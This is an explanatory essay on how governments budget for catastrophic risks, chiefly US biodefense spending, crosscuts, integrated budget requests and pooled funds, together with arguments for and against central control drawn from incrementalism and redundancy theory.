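# Integrated national strategies and spending accounts for catastrophic risk

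## Why governments seldom know what they spend on catastrophic risks

A catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that would kill or ruin people on a national or global scale. Severe pandemics and nuclear war are the usual examples, but governments also spend money to guard against terrorist attacks, nuclear accidents and failures of advanced AI. This spending is spread across many departments. A health ministry pays for vaccines, a defence ministry for protective suits and a farm ministry for testing poultry, and each records the expense in its own budget alongside unrelated spending. Because budgets are divided this way, some governments write national strategies to coordinate the work, and reformers have proposed adding a single account of the money.

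### How a budget comes together

Most national budgets start with departments asking for money. The finance ministry negotiates with each department, the government combines the results into one proposal, and the legislature votes on it. The proposal is closer to a collection of separate agreements than to a single plan.

In the United States, departments bargain with the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which assembles the President's budget. *The Role of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) in Budget Development* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) describes the steps. OMB usually sends guidance to the departments in the spring, and they submit their requests around September, thirteen months before the fiscal year begins. OMB examiners, who each cover a policy area, review the requests, sometimes hold hearings, and make recommendations to their superiors. OMB then tells each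 department what it has approved, a step called passback. A department that disagrees can appeal, in some cases to the President. The finished budget is due in Congress by the first Monday in February, and each department then defends its own part.

At every step, OMB talks with one department at a time, about health with the Health Department and about farms with the Agriculture Department. An examiner could presumably compare all the pandemic requests, but the routine does not require it. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense (2018), a private panel of former officials, noted in *Budget Reform for Biodefense* that OMB at that time gave Congress no analysis of biodefense spending across the government.

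Congress then splits the budget up again. Each chamber's appropriations committee has twelve subcommittees, and each subcommittee writes one bill. *Introduction to the Federal Budget Process* (Saturno 2023) explains that they vote on accounts, each of which is a lump sum for one agency under a heading such as "research" or "salaries and expenses". "Preventing pandemics" is not one of these headings, so nobody votes on it. Officials cannot easily move the money afterwards, because a law of 1809, still in force, requires departments to spend money only on the purposes for which Congress voted it. A health official who thinks the farm laboratories need the money more cannot transfer it to them without authority from Congress.

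Delays in passing budgets make last year's spending pattern even harder to change. When Congress misses the start of the fiscal year on 1 October, it often passes a stopgap law that keeps programmes going at the old rate. It missed the date for fiscal 2026 (the year that began in October 2025), and much of the government shut down until a stopgap passed on 12 November. The stopgap kept the rates of fiscal 2025, which were copied from fiscal 2024, and it too lapsed before Congress finished the health bill on 3 February 2026. In January 2026, most health programmes were therefore running on a division of money about two years old, regardless of the priorities in any new strategy.

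### Following pandemic preparedness through the US budget

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the obvious place to look for pandemic money, is funded through several appropriations bills. Most HHS agencies draw on the bill known as Labor-HHS, but the Food and Drug Administration, which licenses vaccines, draws on the Agriculture bill, and the Indian Health Service draws on the Interior bill (Congressional Research Service, 2026, *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*). In *FY 2026 Appropriations*, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) lists two laws as the sources of its money.

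The fiscal 2026 Labor-HHS law gives the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) $693 million for global health, but most US global health money goes to the State Department through separate legislation. Even someone who read every bill could not find a figure for part of the money, because the National Institutes of Health (NIH) decides how much to spend on some subjects, such as malaria research, after Congress has voted. The health research organisation KFF (2026) therefore listed the combined CDC and NIH total as "not yet known" in *FY 2026 Labor, Health and Human Services, Education, and Related Agencies*. The Senate committee's proposals for fiscal 2027 again divide global health between two bills, according to KFF's *Senate Committee on Appropriations Releases FY 2027 Department of State, Foreign Operations* (2026).

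Health security alone involves too many kinds of work for one department to plausibly run it all. *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs* (Watson and Watson, 2017) describes federal programmes that, since the anthrax letters of 2001, have worked to prevent the spread of weapons, prepared hospitals, bought and stored drugs, watched for diseases that pass between animals and people, and planned for recovery.

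OMB eventually added up federal biodefense spending because Congress required it by law. In its *Report to Congress on Biodefense Activities* (2023), OMB counted $11.3 billion in the President's request for fiscal 2023, spread over sixteen departments and agencies. The largest amounts were for HHS ($6.7 billion), the Defense Department ($1.7 billion) and USAID ($1.2 billion). Agriculture, Homeland Security, State, Energy, the FBI, Veterans Affairs and NASA ($59 million) had smaller amounts, down to about $200,000 for the Justice Department. Where a programme also served other purposes, officials estimated the biodefense share.

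Which agencies belong on such a list is uncertain. In 2018 the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense listed fifteen departments, eight independent agencies and the Smithsonian Institution, and warned that there could be more. The Commission did not name USAID, which was third in OMB's table five years later, though it may have counted the agency under State. It did include the CIA and the Postal Service, which are not in OMB's table.

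### What the total leaves out

The $11.3 billion is probably the closest thing to an official figure for that year, but it deliberately omits a lot. To understand what it leaves out, readers need two distinctions that budget officials routinely use.

Congress sets the level of discretionary funding through yearly appropriations bills and controls the level of mandatory funding through other laws. Typically, a standing law determines who qualifies for a mandatory payment and how much they get, and the government must pay everyone who qualifies. Social Security pensions work this way. Mandatory funding is much larger than discretionary funding. The Labor-HHS law for fiscal 2026 contains $226 billion of discretionary money and about $1.5 trillion of mandatory money.

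OMB's $11.3 billion covers only discretionary funding. The same President's budget also requested $88.2 billion in mandatory funding for pandemic preparedness, to be available over five years (White House 2022, *The Biden Administration's Historic Investment in Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense*). Spread evenly, that is $17.6 billion a year, more than everything in the table combined. OMB disclosed the request in the summary and in a note under the table, but two people could still cite official documents for the President's 2023 pandemic budget and give figures that differ by a factor of more than two.

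The other distinction is between base funding, which Congress votes every year, and supplemental funding, which it votes once, usually after a disaster. Base funding matters in the bargaining because next year's request starts from it. According to the Bipartisan Commission, Congress voted supplemental funding of $7.7 billion for the H1N1 influenza of 2009, $5.4 billion for Ebola in 2014 and $1.1 billion for Zika in 2016. The Zika money took seven months to pass, during which the government paid for part of the response by taking money from existing biodefense programmes. There was a standing Public Health Emergency Fund, but by 2018 it held about $57,000.

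OMB left the COVID-19 supplementals of fiscal 2020 and 2021 out of its count because they were one-time emergency money, not part of the yearly base. HHS's preparedness agency, ASPR, made the same choice to keep the years comparable in its *2022-2026 PHEMCE Budget*, a five-year plan for vaccines, drugs and tests against health emergencies. That seems right for planning, since including the COVID money would produce a spike followed by what looked like a deep cut. But the base figures don't show what the government spent on pandemics in 2020, because they exclude the largest sums.

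Excluding supplemental funding doesn't give a reliable measure of base spending either, because regular and supplemental money can substitute for each other. OMB's figure for fiscal 2023 was $782 million lower than its figure for fiscal 2022, partly because HHS had spent regular money on the Omicron wave in 2022 and partly because older supplemental money was still covering some costs in 2023.

The two distinctions are also independent of each other. Social Security is mandatory and permanent, while the $88.2 billion request was mandatory and would have run out. A regular bill can also include supplemental money. For fiscal 2027, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* lists $209.9 billion of base discretionary funding and, separately, $1 billion of emergency supplemental funding for household energy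 bills. Anyone adding up a total therefore has to check the label on each sum, not just the name of the bill.

Then there is secret money. OMB's table has no classified spending in it, and some of the work against biological attack is presumably classified.

### What a national strategy contains

A national strategy is a government's written plan for a problem that no single department owns. In the United States no general rule fixes what must be in one. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, proposed a standard after the attacks of September 2001, when the administration published seven strategies on terrorism and related threats in under a year. Yim (2004), testifying for GAO in *Combating Terrorism*, named six things that a good strategy should contain:

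- its purpose and scope, and how officials drew it up
- a definition of the problem, with an assessment of the risks
- goals, with priorities, milestones and measures of performance
- the resources it needs: what it will cost, where the money will come from, and where to aim it, weighing risk reduction against cost
- who is responsible for what, and how they coordinate
- how it fits with other strategies and with the plans of those who must carry it out

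GAO then checked the seven strategies against the list. None fully covered resources. Four covered them in part and three not at all, including the National Security Strategy, which sat above the rest. No other item was missing from as many strategies. Yim was fairly forgiving about this, since officials had written the documents in a hurry and even general statements had some value. But an OMB examiner would need cost information to choose between a request for laboratories and a request for masks, and a strategy that lists thirty goals without their costs doesn't provide it.

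### Three different things called a single account

People who want "one account" for a catastrophic risk can mean any of three arrangements that would do very different things.

A hypothetical country spends 100 million a year on pandemic preparedness through three departments. Health spends 40 million on hospitals and 20 million on developing a vaccine. Defence spends 20 million on another vaccine against the same virus and 10 million on protective equipment. Agriculture spends 10 million on testing poultry and pigs. The country's national strategy puts animal testing first, but nobody has ever added up what the three departments spend.

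A *budget crosscut* is a table that adds up what all departments spend on one purpose. Suppose an official publishes one showing that three departments account for 60%, 30% and 10% of the spending. People can then see for the first time that the top priority gets a tenth of the money, and that two departments are paying for similar vaccines. The table doesn't show whether the second vaccine is waste or a sensible backup. It also doesn't reallocate any money, so all three departments can request the same amounts the next year. The US government had a crosscut of this kind for homeland security until Congress dropped the requirement.

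An *integrated budget request* goes further. It is a single proposal to the legislature that covers every department's spending on the purpose and has been checked against the strategy. In this example, the budget office moves 10 million from the Defence vaccine to animal testing and asks for 60, 20 and 20 million. Arctic research provides a US precedent, since a 1984 act requires OMB to consider all agencies' research requests as one and review them against a five-year plan.

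It is still only a request, though. Suppose the invented legislature works like the American one, with a separate spending ceiling for each subcommittee. The defence subcommittee accepts the cut and puts the 10 million into aircraft fuel. The agriculture subcommittee, limited by its own ceiling, provides 12 million for animal testing instead of the 20 million the government wanted. Animal testing gains a little, but the country now spends 92 million on pandemic preparedness, less than it did before integration. In practice, the gap between request and vote can be far wider than this. For fiscal 2026, Congress gave the Labor-HHS bill 29.9% more discretionary money than the President had asked for.

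With a *pooled fund*, the legislature votes a single appropriation that several departments draw on for a shared purpose. In the example, both vaccines and the animal testing might go into a fund of 50 million under a joint board. If bird flu turns up on farms in March, the board can shift 10 million to Agriculture that month without a new vote, provided the fund's rules allow it. In exchange, the legislature gives up some of its control over detail. The hospitals and the protective equipment stay in the budgets of Health and Defence, so a person who looked only at the fund would see half of what the country spends. A pooled fund gives somebody power over money but doesn't reveal the total, which is roughly the reverse of a crosscut.

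That leaves two questions that are easy to confuse. One is whether a government needs to know what it spends on a catastrophic risk, or on all of them. The other is whether a person or body should have enough power over that money to overrule the department that holds it. A finance minister might want the total every year but refuse to let anyone outside the departments control the money, while a general who wants a shared vaccine fund may have no interest in the total.

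## The case for one strategy and one account

Most reformers want a spending total and somebody with enough power to act on it. Americans who work on biodefense (protection against disease, whether from an attack, a laboratory accident or nature) have made this case in the most detail, and have been making it for about twenty years. The problem they describe can arise even if every department does its own job well.

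### How sensible departments can add up to a bad plan

If a new flu passes from chickens to farm workers, agriculture officials test the flocks, health officials treat the workers, and intelligence analysts may have to work out whether somebody released the virus on purpose. No single department could do all of this. Staff at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, counted 414 biodefense responsibilities spread across 22 public bodies. Bartels and Brookes (2020) cite the count in *Clear Lines of Responsibility Would Facilitate Implementation of the National Biodefense Strategy*, a paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

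Biodefense is also a small part of what most of these departments do. Bartels and Brookes, relying on an academic estimate, put federal spending on health security in fiscal 2019 at $13.6 billion across twelve agencies, less than 1% of the more than $2 trillion those agencies managed. A department head who trims biodefense to protect the department's main work is acting reasonably. Officials at four agencies told GAO that they were reluctant to move resources from their core missions to the wider biodefense effort.

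Officials also tend to choose among their own programmes. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense complained in 2018 that environmental biodetection (testing the surroundings for germs) was getting millions of dollars a year despite its doubtful value, while hospitals were getting pennies per person to prepare. The Commission probably had BioWatch in mind, a Homeland Security system for detecting germs in the air of large cities. In *The National Blueprint for Biodefense* (2024), it called BioWatch a waste of money. A Homeland Security official who agreed would more likely compare BioWatch with border patrols than with hospitals, which are the responsibility of HHS. Somebody has to put detectors and hospitals in one list before anyone can see that the money for detectors might be better spent on hospitals.

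After finding a gap or an overlap, a government still has to decide what to do about it. In the invented country, the choice to keep or drop the second vaccine depends on priorities, and Health and Defence will each give the answer that suits its own mission. Reformers therefore want one strategy for all the departments, written by an office above them.

Proponents also want to tie the strategy to the budget. In an interview with Myers (2018) in *Management and Budgeting for Biodefense Threats*, Ellen Carlin, an adviser to the Commission, described budgeting as deciding what comes first. If a strategy has no money attached, each department still chooses which parts to pay for according to its own priorities, which is the problem the strategy was supposed to fix.

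The most striking evidence for this last step comes from *Protecting Americans from Biological Threats* (Friedrichs, Morrison and colleagues, 2026), by a working group at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. The group wrote that every administration since 1996 had published a strategy or plan against biological threats, that Congress had fully funded none of them, and that no administration had fully carried one out. But few government plans of any kind would count as fully funded or fully carried out, and members of Congress may have considered some of the unfunded items and decided against them.

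The most convincing part of the argument is the case for better information. It's hard to think of a good reason for a government not to know roughly what it spends on preventing a pandemic. Giving a central office power over the money is harder to justify, because the office would have to choose better than departments and legislators do by bargaining, and by enough to make up for the extra paperwork and delay. Examples of gaps don't show that it would, and the reformers mostly assume it.

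### From a plan to a budget

At first, reformers asked mainly for a plan. After the anthrax letters of 2001, federal spending on bioterrorism grew from about $7.1 billion in 2002 to about $12 billion in 2004, according to an estimate in *Fighting Bioterrorism*, a report from the Chemical and Biological Arms Control Institute. The report concluded that both Congress and the executive were nevertheless allocating the money without a single strategy. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, funded the research and publicised it in *Sam Nunn says the U.S. Urgently Needs a National Biodefense Strategy*.

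Nunn, a former senator who co-chaired NTI, wanted goals, priorities, milestones and a clear division of responsibilities. His colleague Margaret Hamburg complained that nobody was making sure the new research money went to the most critical needs, and that many states were cutting the public health services that would have to respond to an attack. Her only request about the budget was for more transparency.

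By 2018 Congress had ordered the executive to write a national biodefense strategy, and the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense turned to how to pay for it. The Commission proposed that OMB issue a compulsory data call every year, well before Congress considered any funding. Each department would have to list all its biodefense programmes under one shared definition and report each programme's past costs, its future funding needs, and whether it served a requirement in the national strategy. The list would include programmes that served no requirement, which would presumably be the first candidates for cuts. The Commission meant the data call to supply missing information, since even the appropriations committees weren't asking for a total.

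The Vice President and the head of OMB would use the answers to build a crosscut and search it for gaps and overlaps. OMB would do this before issuing its guidance for the coming year, so that departments would know about the gaps while writing their requests. The Commission proposed this to fix budgets that start from last year's amount regardless of how the threat has changed.

OMB's examiners would check whether each request fit the strategy and was supported by evidence of results. A 1993 law already required agencies to measure their performance, but the Commission objected that agencies could comply without showing that anybody was safer. A department might, for example, report how many detectors it had installed but not how many hours of warning they give. The Commission also wanted one senior OMB official to manage the whole biodefense portfolio, and it wanted the Vice President to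 be able to set priorities among departments through a council of deputy secretaries.

Congress would then receive an integrated budget request containing the crosscut, each programme's results, an explanation of how each programme served the strategy, and a plan for the current year and the next four. The Defense Department already produces such a plan. The Commission hoped that a biodefense version would force officials to look further ahead and let companies see what the government expected to buy, although a later Congress could vote for something else.

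These steps would help little if Congress then divided the request among its subcommittees. The Commission wanted the leaders of both chambers to appoint a temporary working group to address this problem, with members from both parties and from every committee that handles some part of biodefense. The group might propose a biodefense authorisation act with set spending levels, an overall biodefense figure in each chamber's yearly budget resolution, and a way for the twelve appropriations subcommittees to coordinate. This is the vaguest part of the design, and it covers the stage at which legislators decide how much to spend. The Commission gave OMB fairly exact instructions but left members of Congress to work out how they would share power over spending.

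The Commission also proposed multi-year funding, because yearly funding makes it hard for local governments to build anything lasting and puts off drug companies. Carlin told Myers that companies often plan five or ten years ahead and struggle to see a government that offers one year of funding as a serious partner. Project BioShield was a good precedent. Congress created it in 2004 with a $5.6 billion reserve for buying drugs and vaccines over ten years, and the national stockpile gained fourteen products.

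Finally, the Commission wanted at least $2 billion in the nearly empty Public Health Emergency Fund, so that the government would not have to wait for supplemental funding after an outbreak had begun, which is slow and costly. The money would not expire, Congress would top it up every year, and officials could sometimes use it before anyone had declared an emergency. Members of Congress had proposed amounts from $300 million to $5 billion. Two billion dollars would have covered what Congress voted for Zika, but well under half of what it voted for Ebola.

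A government could adopt multi-year funding and an emergency fund without a strategy or an account. Congress created BioShield fourteen years before the Commission's report, when there was no integrated biodefense request. Multi-year funding can even conflict with a strategy, because money that Congress has promised for ten years is hard to move when the strategy changes. The Commission recognised this and wanted Congress to keep caps on such advance funding. The fourteen products are evidence for multi-year funding, but little evidence about whether central control of the budget would work.

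### What reformers asked for after 2018

Bartels and Brookes published their Heritage paper in June 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. They thought nobody could say whether $13.6 billion was too much or too little until someone had matched the money to the tasks. They wanted OMB to track spending by purpose as well as by department, and Congress to demand budgets in that form. They also asked the White House to make clear who was responsible for the strategy. The administration had chosen the Secretary of HHS to lead the steering committee, but the Secretary cannot give orders to the Defense Department.

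This version of the argument can appeal to people who disagree about how much the government should spend. Someone who thinks hospitals are underfunded can expect the account to show the shortfall, and a fiscal conservative can hope it will reveal possible savings.

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense kept most of its budget design in 2024, including the data call, the test against the strategy, the five-year plan and multi-year money. These are the main changes:

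| | 2018 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | The Vice President | The National Security Advisor, with the role written into law |
| Crosscut | Congress should bring one back, with more detail | OMB should add detail to the one it now produces |
| Cost of the strategy | A five-year plan for programmes | The same, plus a budget for each requirement in the strategy |
| Department requests | Departments follow OMB's guidance | They also write professional judgement budgets, which OMB passes to Congress |
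| Working group in Congress | One temporary group | A new group in every Congress |
| Emergency fund | At least $2 billion | At least $10 billion |

The change of leader followed years of reorganization. The Obama administration considered putting the Vice President in charge but instead restored a biodefense directorate at the National Security Council, the President's forum for security policy. The Trump administration closed that directorate, and the Biden administration reopened it in 2021. Congress then created a separate White House pandemic office. The two offices split the work, and the Commission thought this division made the strategy harder to carry out.

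OMB's first biodefense crosscut gave Congress a table of about $12 billion in spending for fiscal 2022. The Commission called it a promising start but still wanted an integrated budget request. OMB had not matched the spending to the duties the strategy gave each department, or said whether it would use the figures to decide future requests.

Professional judgement budgets, in which an agency estimates what it needs without regard to competing claims on the money, fit rather awkwardly with the rest of the design. They could be useful for showing members of Congress what the experts wanted before OMB cut it down. But every agency has a reason to estimate high, and estimates that leave out competing claims don't help anyone choose between those claims.

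The bigger emergency fund reflects COVID-19, when Congress and the White House disagreed for nearly two months over how much money to provide. The Commission also wrote that the pandemic would not have taken such a deadly toll if the country had quickly adopted the 33 recommendations in its first report, from 2015. That may be true, but unifying the budget was only one of the 33, and nobody has a good way to estimate how many lives it alone would have saved.

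In February 2026 the CSIS working group (Friedrichs and colleagues) went further and proposed a White House Office of Biopreparedness, inside the National Security Council, with direct authority over budgets. The office would update the strategy, write an integrated investment plan, review the country's stock of drugs and vaccines every year, and coordinate the response to an outbreak. The group compared its "budget integration authority" to the Director of National Intelligence's oversight of the intelligence agencies' budgets. This authority would cover eight departments (Defense, State, Veterans Affairs, HHS, Energy, Justice, Agriculture and the Interior), the Environmental Protection Agency and the intelligence agencies.

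In 2018 the Commission wanted White House officials to advise and OMB to assemble the budget request. The new office would integrate both requests and spending plans, so it might influence departments both before and after Congress votes. But Friedrichs and colleagues did not explain what would happen if a department refused to change its request, or whether OMB could overrule the office. Their list of departments also omits Homeland Security, which is odd for a plan that includes replacing BioWatch. Mauroni, in *U.S. Biopreparedness Needs Direction, But Does This Study Provide It?*, doubted that Congress would accept an integrated budget, since its members like separate funds for separate groups.

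The group had a practical reason to want a common account, because without one a President's critics and defenders can each pick the total that suits them. It calculated that the President's fiscal 2026 budget would cut $3.4 billion, or about 11%, from $30.3 billion of existing biodefense funding, and added that cuts to general science and public health would do further damage. That $30.3 billion is more than two and a half times the $11.3 billion that OMB counted in the fiscal 2023 request. Spending can change in three years, but a difference this large suggests that the group and OMB were counting different things.

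Agreement among these groups is weaker evidence than it might seem, because some of the same people were involved in more than one of them. Hamburg, who spoke for NTI about the early report, was a member of the Commission by 2024. Friedrichs was the first director of the White House pandemic office. They know the problem from experience, but they may also be inclined to think that offices like their own should have more power. Heritage is a partial exception, since its analysts reached similar conclusions through work on defence budgeting.

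### From biodefense to every catastrophic risk

British reformers have asked for a strategy that covers all serious emergencies. In *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a House of Lords committee argued that the government relied too heavily on planning for one risk at a time and should build the country's general resilience. It proposed an Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a government chief risk officer. The government did not create that office. In its December 2022 resilience framework, it announced a less powerful post, a Head of Resilience, and left departments to lead on their own risks.

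Heather Hallett, who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded in her first report (2024) that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Its only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza. She recommended a single UK-wide strategy for civil emergencies that affect the whole system of government, reviewed at least every three years. She also wanted the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, to take over responsibility for such emergencies from the lead departments. In its January 2025 reply, the government accepted that the centre should do more but kept the system of lead departments. Hallett and the Lords committee both focused more on leadership and planning than on totalling the spending.

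American policy has recently moved away from planning for all hazards together. Under Executive Order 14239, the Trump administration is shifting disaster planning towards state and local governments and replacing the "all-hazards" approach with a "risk-informed" one, according to *The Future of PAHPA and National Public Health Preparedness* by ASTHO, the association of state health officials.

Much of the biodefense argument applies to catastrophic risks in general. Nuclear accidents and failures of advanced AI also cross departmental boundaries, and departments have the same reasons to put their main business first. A severe pandemic and a nuclear accident could both fill hospitals, break supply chains and require the government to reach frightened people quickly. If three departments plan separately, they may all count on the same hospital beds. Only someone who reads the plans together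 will notice this, and that person doesn't need to know which disaster is more likely.

A wider strategy could also reveal new dangers that no department regards as its job. The Commission could find neglected programmes within biodefense because the government already recognised biodefense as a subject, but a danger that belongs to no department will be missing from every departmental budget and every single-hazard strategy. A list of all catastrophic risks, with the official responsible for each and the money assigned to it, would at least show which risks lack an official or funding.

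The case for moving money from preventing one risk to preventing another also depends on somebody being able to compare what the money would achieve in each. Within biodefense this is hard but often manageable. A vaccine and a hospital ward can both save people from the same outbreak, so experts can argue about them using the same model of how the disease spreads. There is no such shared model for comparing poultry testing with nuclear safety.

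The choice between two programmes can depend on a probability that nobody knows well, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that spending 10 million on poultry testing would lower the yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 100,000 people from 1% to 0.9%, saving an average of 100 lives a year. Spending the same amount on nuclear safety would halve the yearly chance of an accident that kills a million people, from 0.02% to 0.01%, which would also save an average of 100 lives a year. But too few accidents of this kind have happened for anyone to be sure of the 0.02%. If the true chance is ten times higher, halving it saves an average of 1,000 lives a year, and nuclear safety is the much better use of the money. If it is ten times lower, halving it saves an average of 10, and poultry testing is better.

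An account of spending contains none of these probabilities. A minister could see from it that poultry testing gets 10 million and some other risk gets nothing, and would have good reason to ask why. The other risk might be badly neglected, or there might be nothing useful to spend money on yet.

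## The case for leaving priorities and money with departments

Some opponents of a strong central office want the government to add up its spending but see no reason to let anyone overrule the departments. Others doubt that one strategy can sensibly direct so many programmes. The best arguments for the second view come from the American political scientists Charles Lindblom, Martin Landau and Aaron Wildavsky, who wrote about government decisions in general between 1959 and 1973.

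### Counting the money without controlling it

American natural disasters show why people want a spending total and how hard it is to get one. In September 2016 GAO published the first broad count of federal disaster spending. Schroeder, in *We don't know how much we spend on disasters*, gave the total as $27.7 billion a year across 17 departments and agencies. She complained that this covered only the federal government, so nobody knew what the whole country was spending.

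Her employer, a non-profit research organisation, tried to fill the gap by asking the states, as The Pew Charitable Trusts' *What We Don't Know About State Spending on Natural Disasters Could Cost Us* (2018) describes. In December 2016 the researchers sent a spreadsheet to the emergency management offices of all fifty states and the District of Columbia. They asked officials to enter what the state had spent on its own programmes in fiscal 2012 to 2016, what it had spent on projects that the federal government would partly refund, and what refunds it had received. The researchers added the two kinds of spending and subtracted the refunds. To make the job easier, they filled in whatever was already public, and they followed up with states about gaps and errors until September 2017.

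Only 23 states supplied any figures, and only eight could refine them enough for a detailed comparison. In Colorado, finance staff could see other departments' spending in a shared accounting system, but each department coded it differently. One state recorded costs by disaster and couldn't split them by year, and another had changed its accounting system and lost access to the old records. Emergency offices mostly had no authority to demand figures from other departments, and some were busy with disasters. Florida had more uniform records. Twelve of its agencies reported disaster spending, as a former mayor of Charleston noted in The Hill, but the state's emergency division knows what most of them spent because it repays them from a central fund.

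Even the eight best sets of figures need careful reading. Arkansas appears to have spent minus $135 million because it received large refunds for disasters before 2012. The five-year total for the eight states is $176 million, or $311 million without Arkansas. Readers also can't simply add the state figures to the federal total, because GAO counted man-made disasters and health emergencies, which Pew had told the states to leave out. Pew's own federal figure, based on GAO's data and adjusted for inflation, is $25.5 billion a year, which is lower than Schroeder's.

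Pew recommended that governors and legislators commit to tracking disaster spending in a standard way, with a national effort to make the figures comparable between states. It wanted the figures to include local spending and to separate the phases of a disaster. Above all, it wanted figures on mitigation, such as strengthening buildings before an earthquake. Research that Pew cited had found that each dollar spent on mitigation saves an average of six dollars later. FEMA, the federal disaster agency, wanted the country to quadruple its investment in mitigation by 2023, but nobody knew how much the states were already spending on it, so FEMA had no baseline for measuring progress.

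The people who already control budgets can use a spending total themselves. Anne Stauffer, who directed the project, said "You can't manage what you don't track" in Wyoming Public Media's *Lack Of Data On State Spending For Natural Disasters Could Be Costly* (2018), but she and her colleagues did not ask for an office that could move the money. A governor might notice that the state pays for repairs after every flood and almost nothing for flood walls, or an agriculture department might discover that the health department runs a similar laboratory and offer to share it. Neither requires anyone to give up power or decide whether a flood matters more than an earthquake.

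The survey suggests that counting spending takes some authority, since the emergency offices couldn't make other departments answer. But the power to require answers is much smaller than the power to control spending. A statistics office, for example, can require a company to report its sales without having any say in what the company sells.

A bigger worry is that asking for better figures won't change much. PreventionWeb's *How states can manage the challenges of paying for natural disasters* describes later work in which Pew again urged states to track spending across all their agencies. Pew's studies from 2018 to 2022 found that data on disaster spending were lacking and that governments funded mitigation inconsistently and insufficiently, according to a PreventionWeb summary. Pew then drew up strategies for state budget officials.

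### Small steps and many watchdogs

The comprehensive method that planners recommend may be more than any official can manage. Lindblom (1959), in *The Science of "Muddling" Through*, imagined an administrator in charge of policy on inflation. He could list everything people value that inflation affects, such as full employment and the safety of small savings, and decide how much of one is worth giving up for another. He could then list every possible policy, including the abolition of all markets, and calculate which does best. Lindblom thought nobody had the knowledge or the time to do this for a complex problem. In practice, administrators pick a simple goal such as steady prices, compare a few policies that differ slightly from the current one, choose, and come back to the problem later. Because each change is small, they can usually fix their mistakes.

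People tend to decide this way when they are unsure what will happen or disagree about basic values, according to *Lindblom's lament*, a later article on the theory. Both conditions hold for catastrophic risks. Experts can't reliably estimate the yearly chance of nuclear war, and citizens disagree about how much to spend now on a disaster that may not come in their lifetimes.

Lindblom argued that even if each official ignores most of what matters, the government as a whole need not, because every important interest has a watchdog somewhere. *Assessing incrementalism* explains that he thought agencies and groups pressing their own concerns would often protect society's values better than one office trying to consider all of them. Wikisum's notes on his later book, *The intelligence of democracy*, compare this to pedestrians who avoid each other by passing on the right without anyone directing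 them.

Lindblom also examined the federal budget. *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures* describes how one set of committees authorises programmes and another funds them, while nobody systematically weighs the costs and benefits of one programme against those of another. He thought these features, which reformers still complain about, were less of a defect than they looked.

In the invented country with three departments, Agriculture might ask for 12 million for animal testing instead of 10 million. Health would object if the money came out of its hospitals, and the two would bargain without anyone having to value flocks and hospital beds on a common scale. A year later they could check whether the extra tests had found infected flocks sooner, and adjust the amount again.

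Catastrophic risks are an awkward case for this method because it depends on noticing mistakes. Farmers complain within months if a government sets their subsidy too low, but a government that buys too few vaccines for a pandemic may not find out for thirty years, when it's too late to correct the error. Farmers and hospitals also have watchdogs to speak for them, but people who aren't born yet don't, and neither do dangers that no department regards as its job. Lindblom admitted that officials who move in small steps can overlook an excellent policy because it is too far from the current one.

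Lindblom's criticism of comprehensive planning has lasted better than his alternative. Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, judged that the evidence for the criticism had grown stronger since 1959. Bendor also found that hardly anyone now uses small steps as a complete strategy, but that the separate techniques are thriving, often combined with the search for a best option that Lindblom associated with planners. A budget office could presumably do the same, comparing a few modest changes across departments each year without trying to plan everything.

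The lack of feedback is a problem for a central office too. If it buys too little vaccine, it won't find out any sooner than the departments would, and the mistake will be bigger if it has put all its money into one programme.

### When a second programme is worth having

Landau (1969) opened *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* with a flight that had a rudder problem. The pilot landed safely by using other features of the aircraft. Landau pointed out that airliners are reliable because they are very redundant, with several ways of doing the same job. Administrators usually try to eliminate overlap between units, but an organisation without overlap works only if every unit does its job perfectly.

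Landau borrowed the mathematics from John von Neumann, who had shown that engineers can build a reliable system from unreliable parts by adding spares. Each extra spare cuts the chance of failure by a multiple, according to a passage quoted in *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a post on the defence purchasing blog Acquisition Talk. Farnam Street gives an example from Bendor's *Parallel Systems* in which a car has two independent brake circuits. If each fails one time in ten, both fail together one time in a hundred.

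Suppose the invented country has two programmes for detecting outbreaks. One tests hospital patients and the other tests sewage. Each costs 10 million a year and misses 20% of outbreaks. If the misses are independent, the chance that both miss an outbreak is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. Out of 100 outbreaks, the hospital tests miss 20, and the sewage tests find 16 of those.

A budget crosscut would show two lines labelled "outbreak detection", each costing 10 million. Even with a column for results, both would be listed as detecting 80% of outbreaks. An official looking for savings could easily conclude that one programme is waste. Cutting it would save 10 million, but the country would then miss 20% of outbreaks instead of 4%.

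Part of the trouble is that people use "redundancy" for several arrangements. Blanken and Lepore, in *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy*, distinguish true redundancy from expanded capacity, portfolio diversification and mission overlap. A pair of laboratories, for instance, would appear the same way in the table whether they repeated each other's tests, handled more samples between them, tried different methods, or overlapped only at the edges of two different jobs.

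However, the 4% assumes that the two programmes fail independently. In a passage quoted in McCormack's *Rechtin on Ultraquality*, Eberhardt Rechtin, an engineer who designed space communication networks, warned that multiplying the two chances of failure is valid only under that condition. Suppose both programmes send their samples to the same laboratory, and every miss happens because its test can't recognise a new strain. Both programmes then miss the same 20 outbreaks in every 100, and the second adds nothing. The official who called it waste would be right, though the crosscut wouldn't show why.

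Real programmes probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose the laboratory fails in 10% of outbreaks, so both programmes miss those, and each programme independently misses one in nine of the rest. Each still misses 20% overall (10% plus a ninth of 90%), but only about 11% of outbreaks are missed by both. A third programme using the same laboratory would barely help, because it would also miss the 10% in which the laboratory fails, so the government would do better to pay for a second laboratory.

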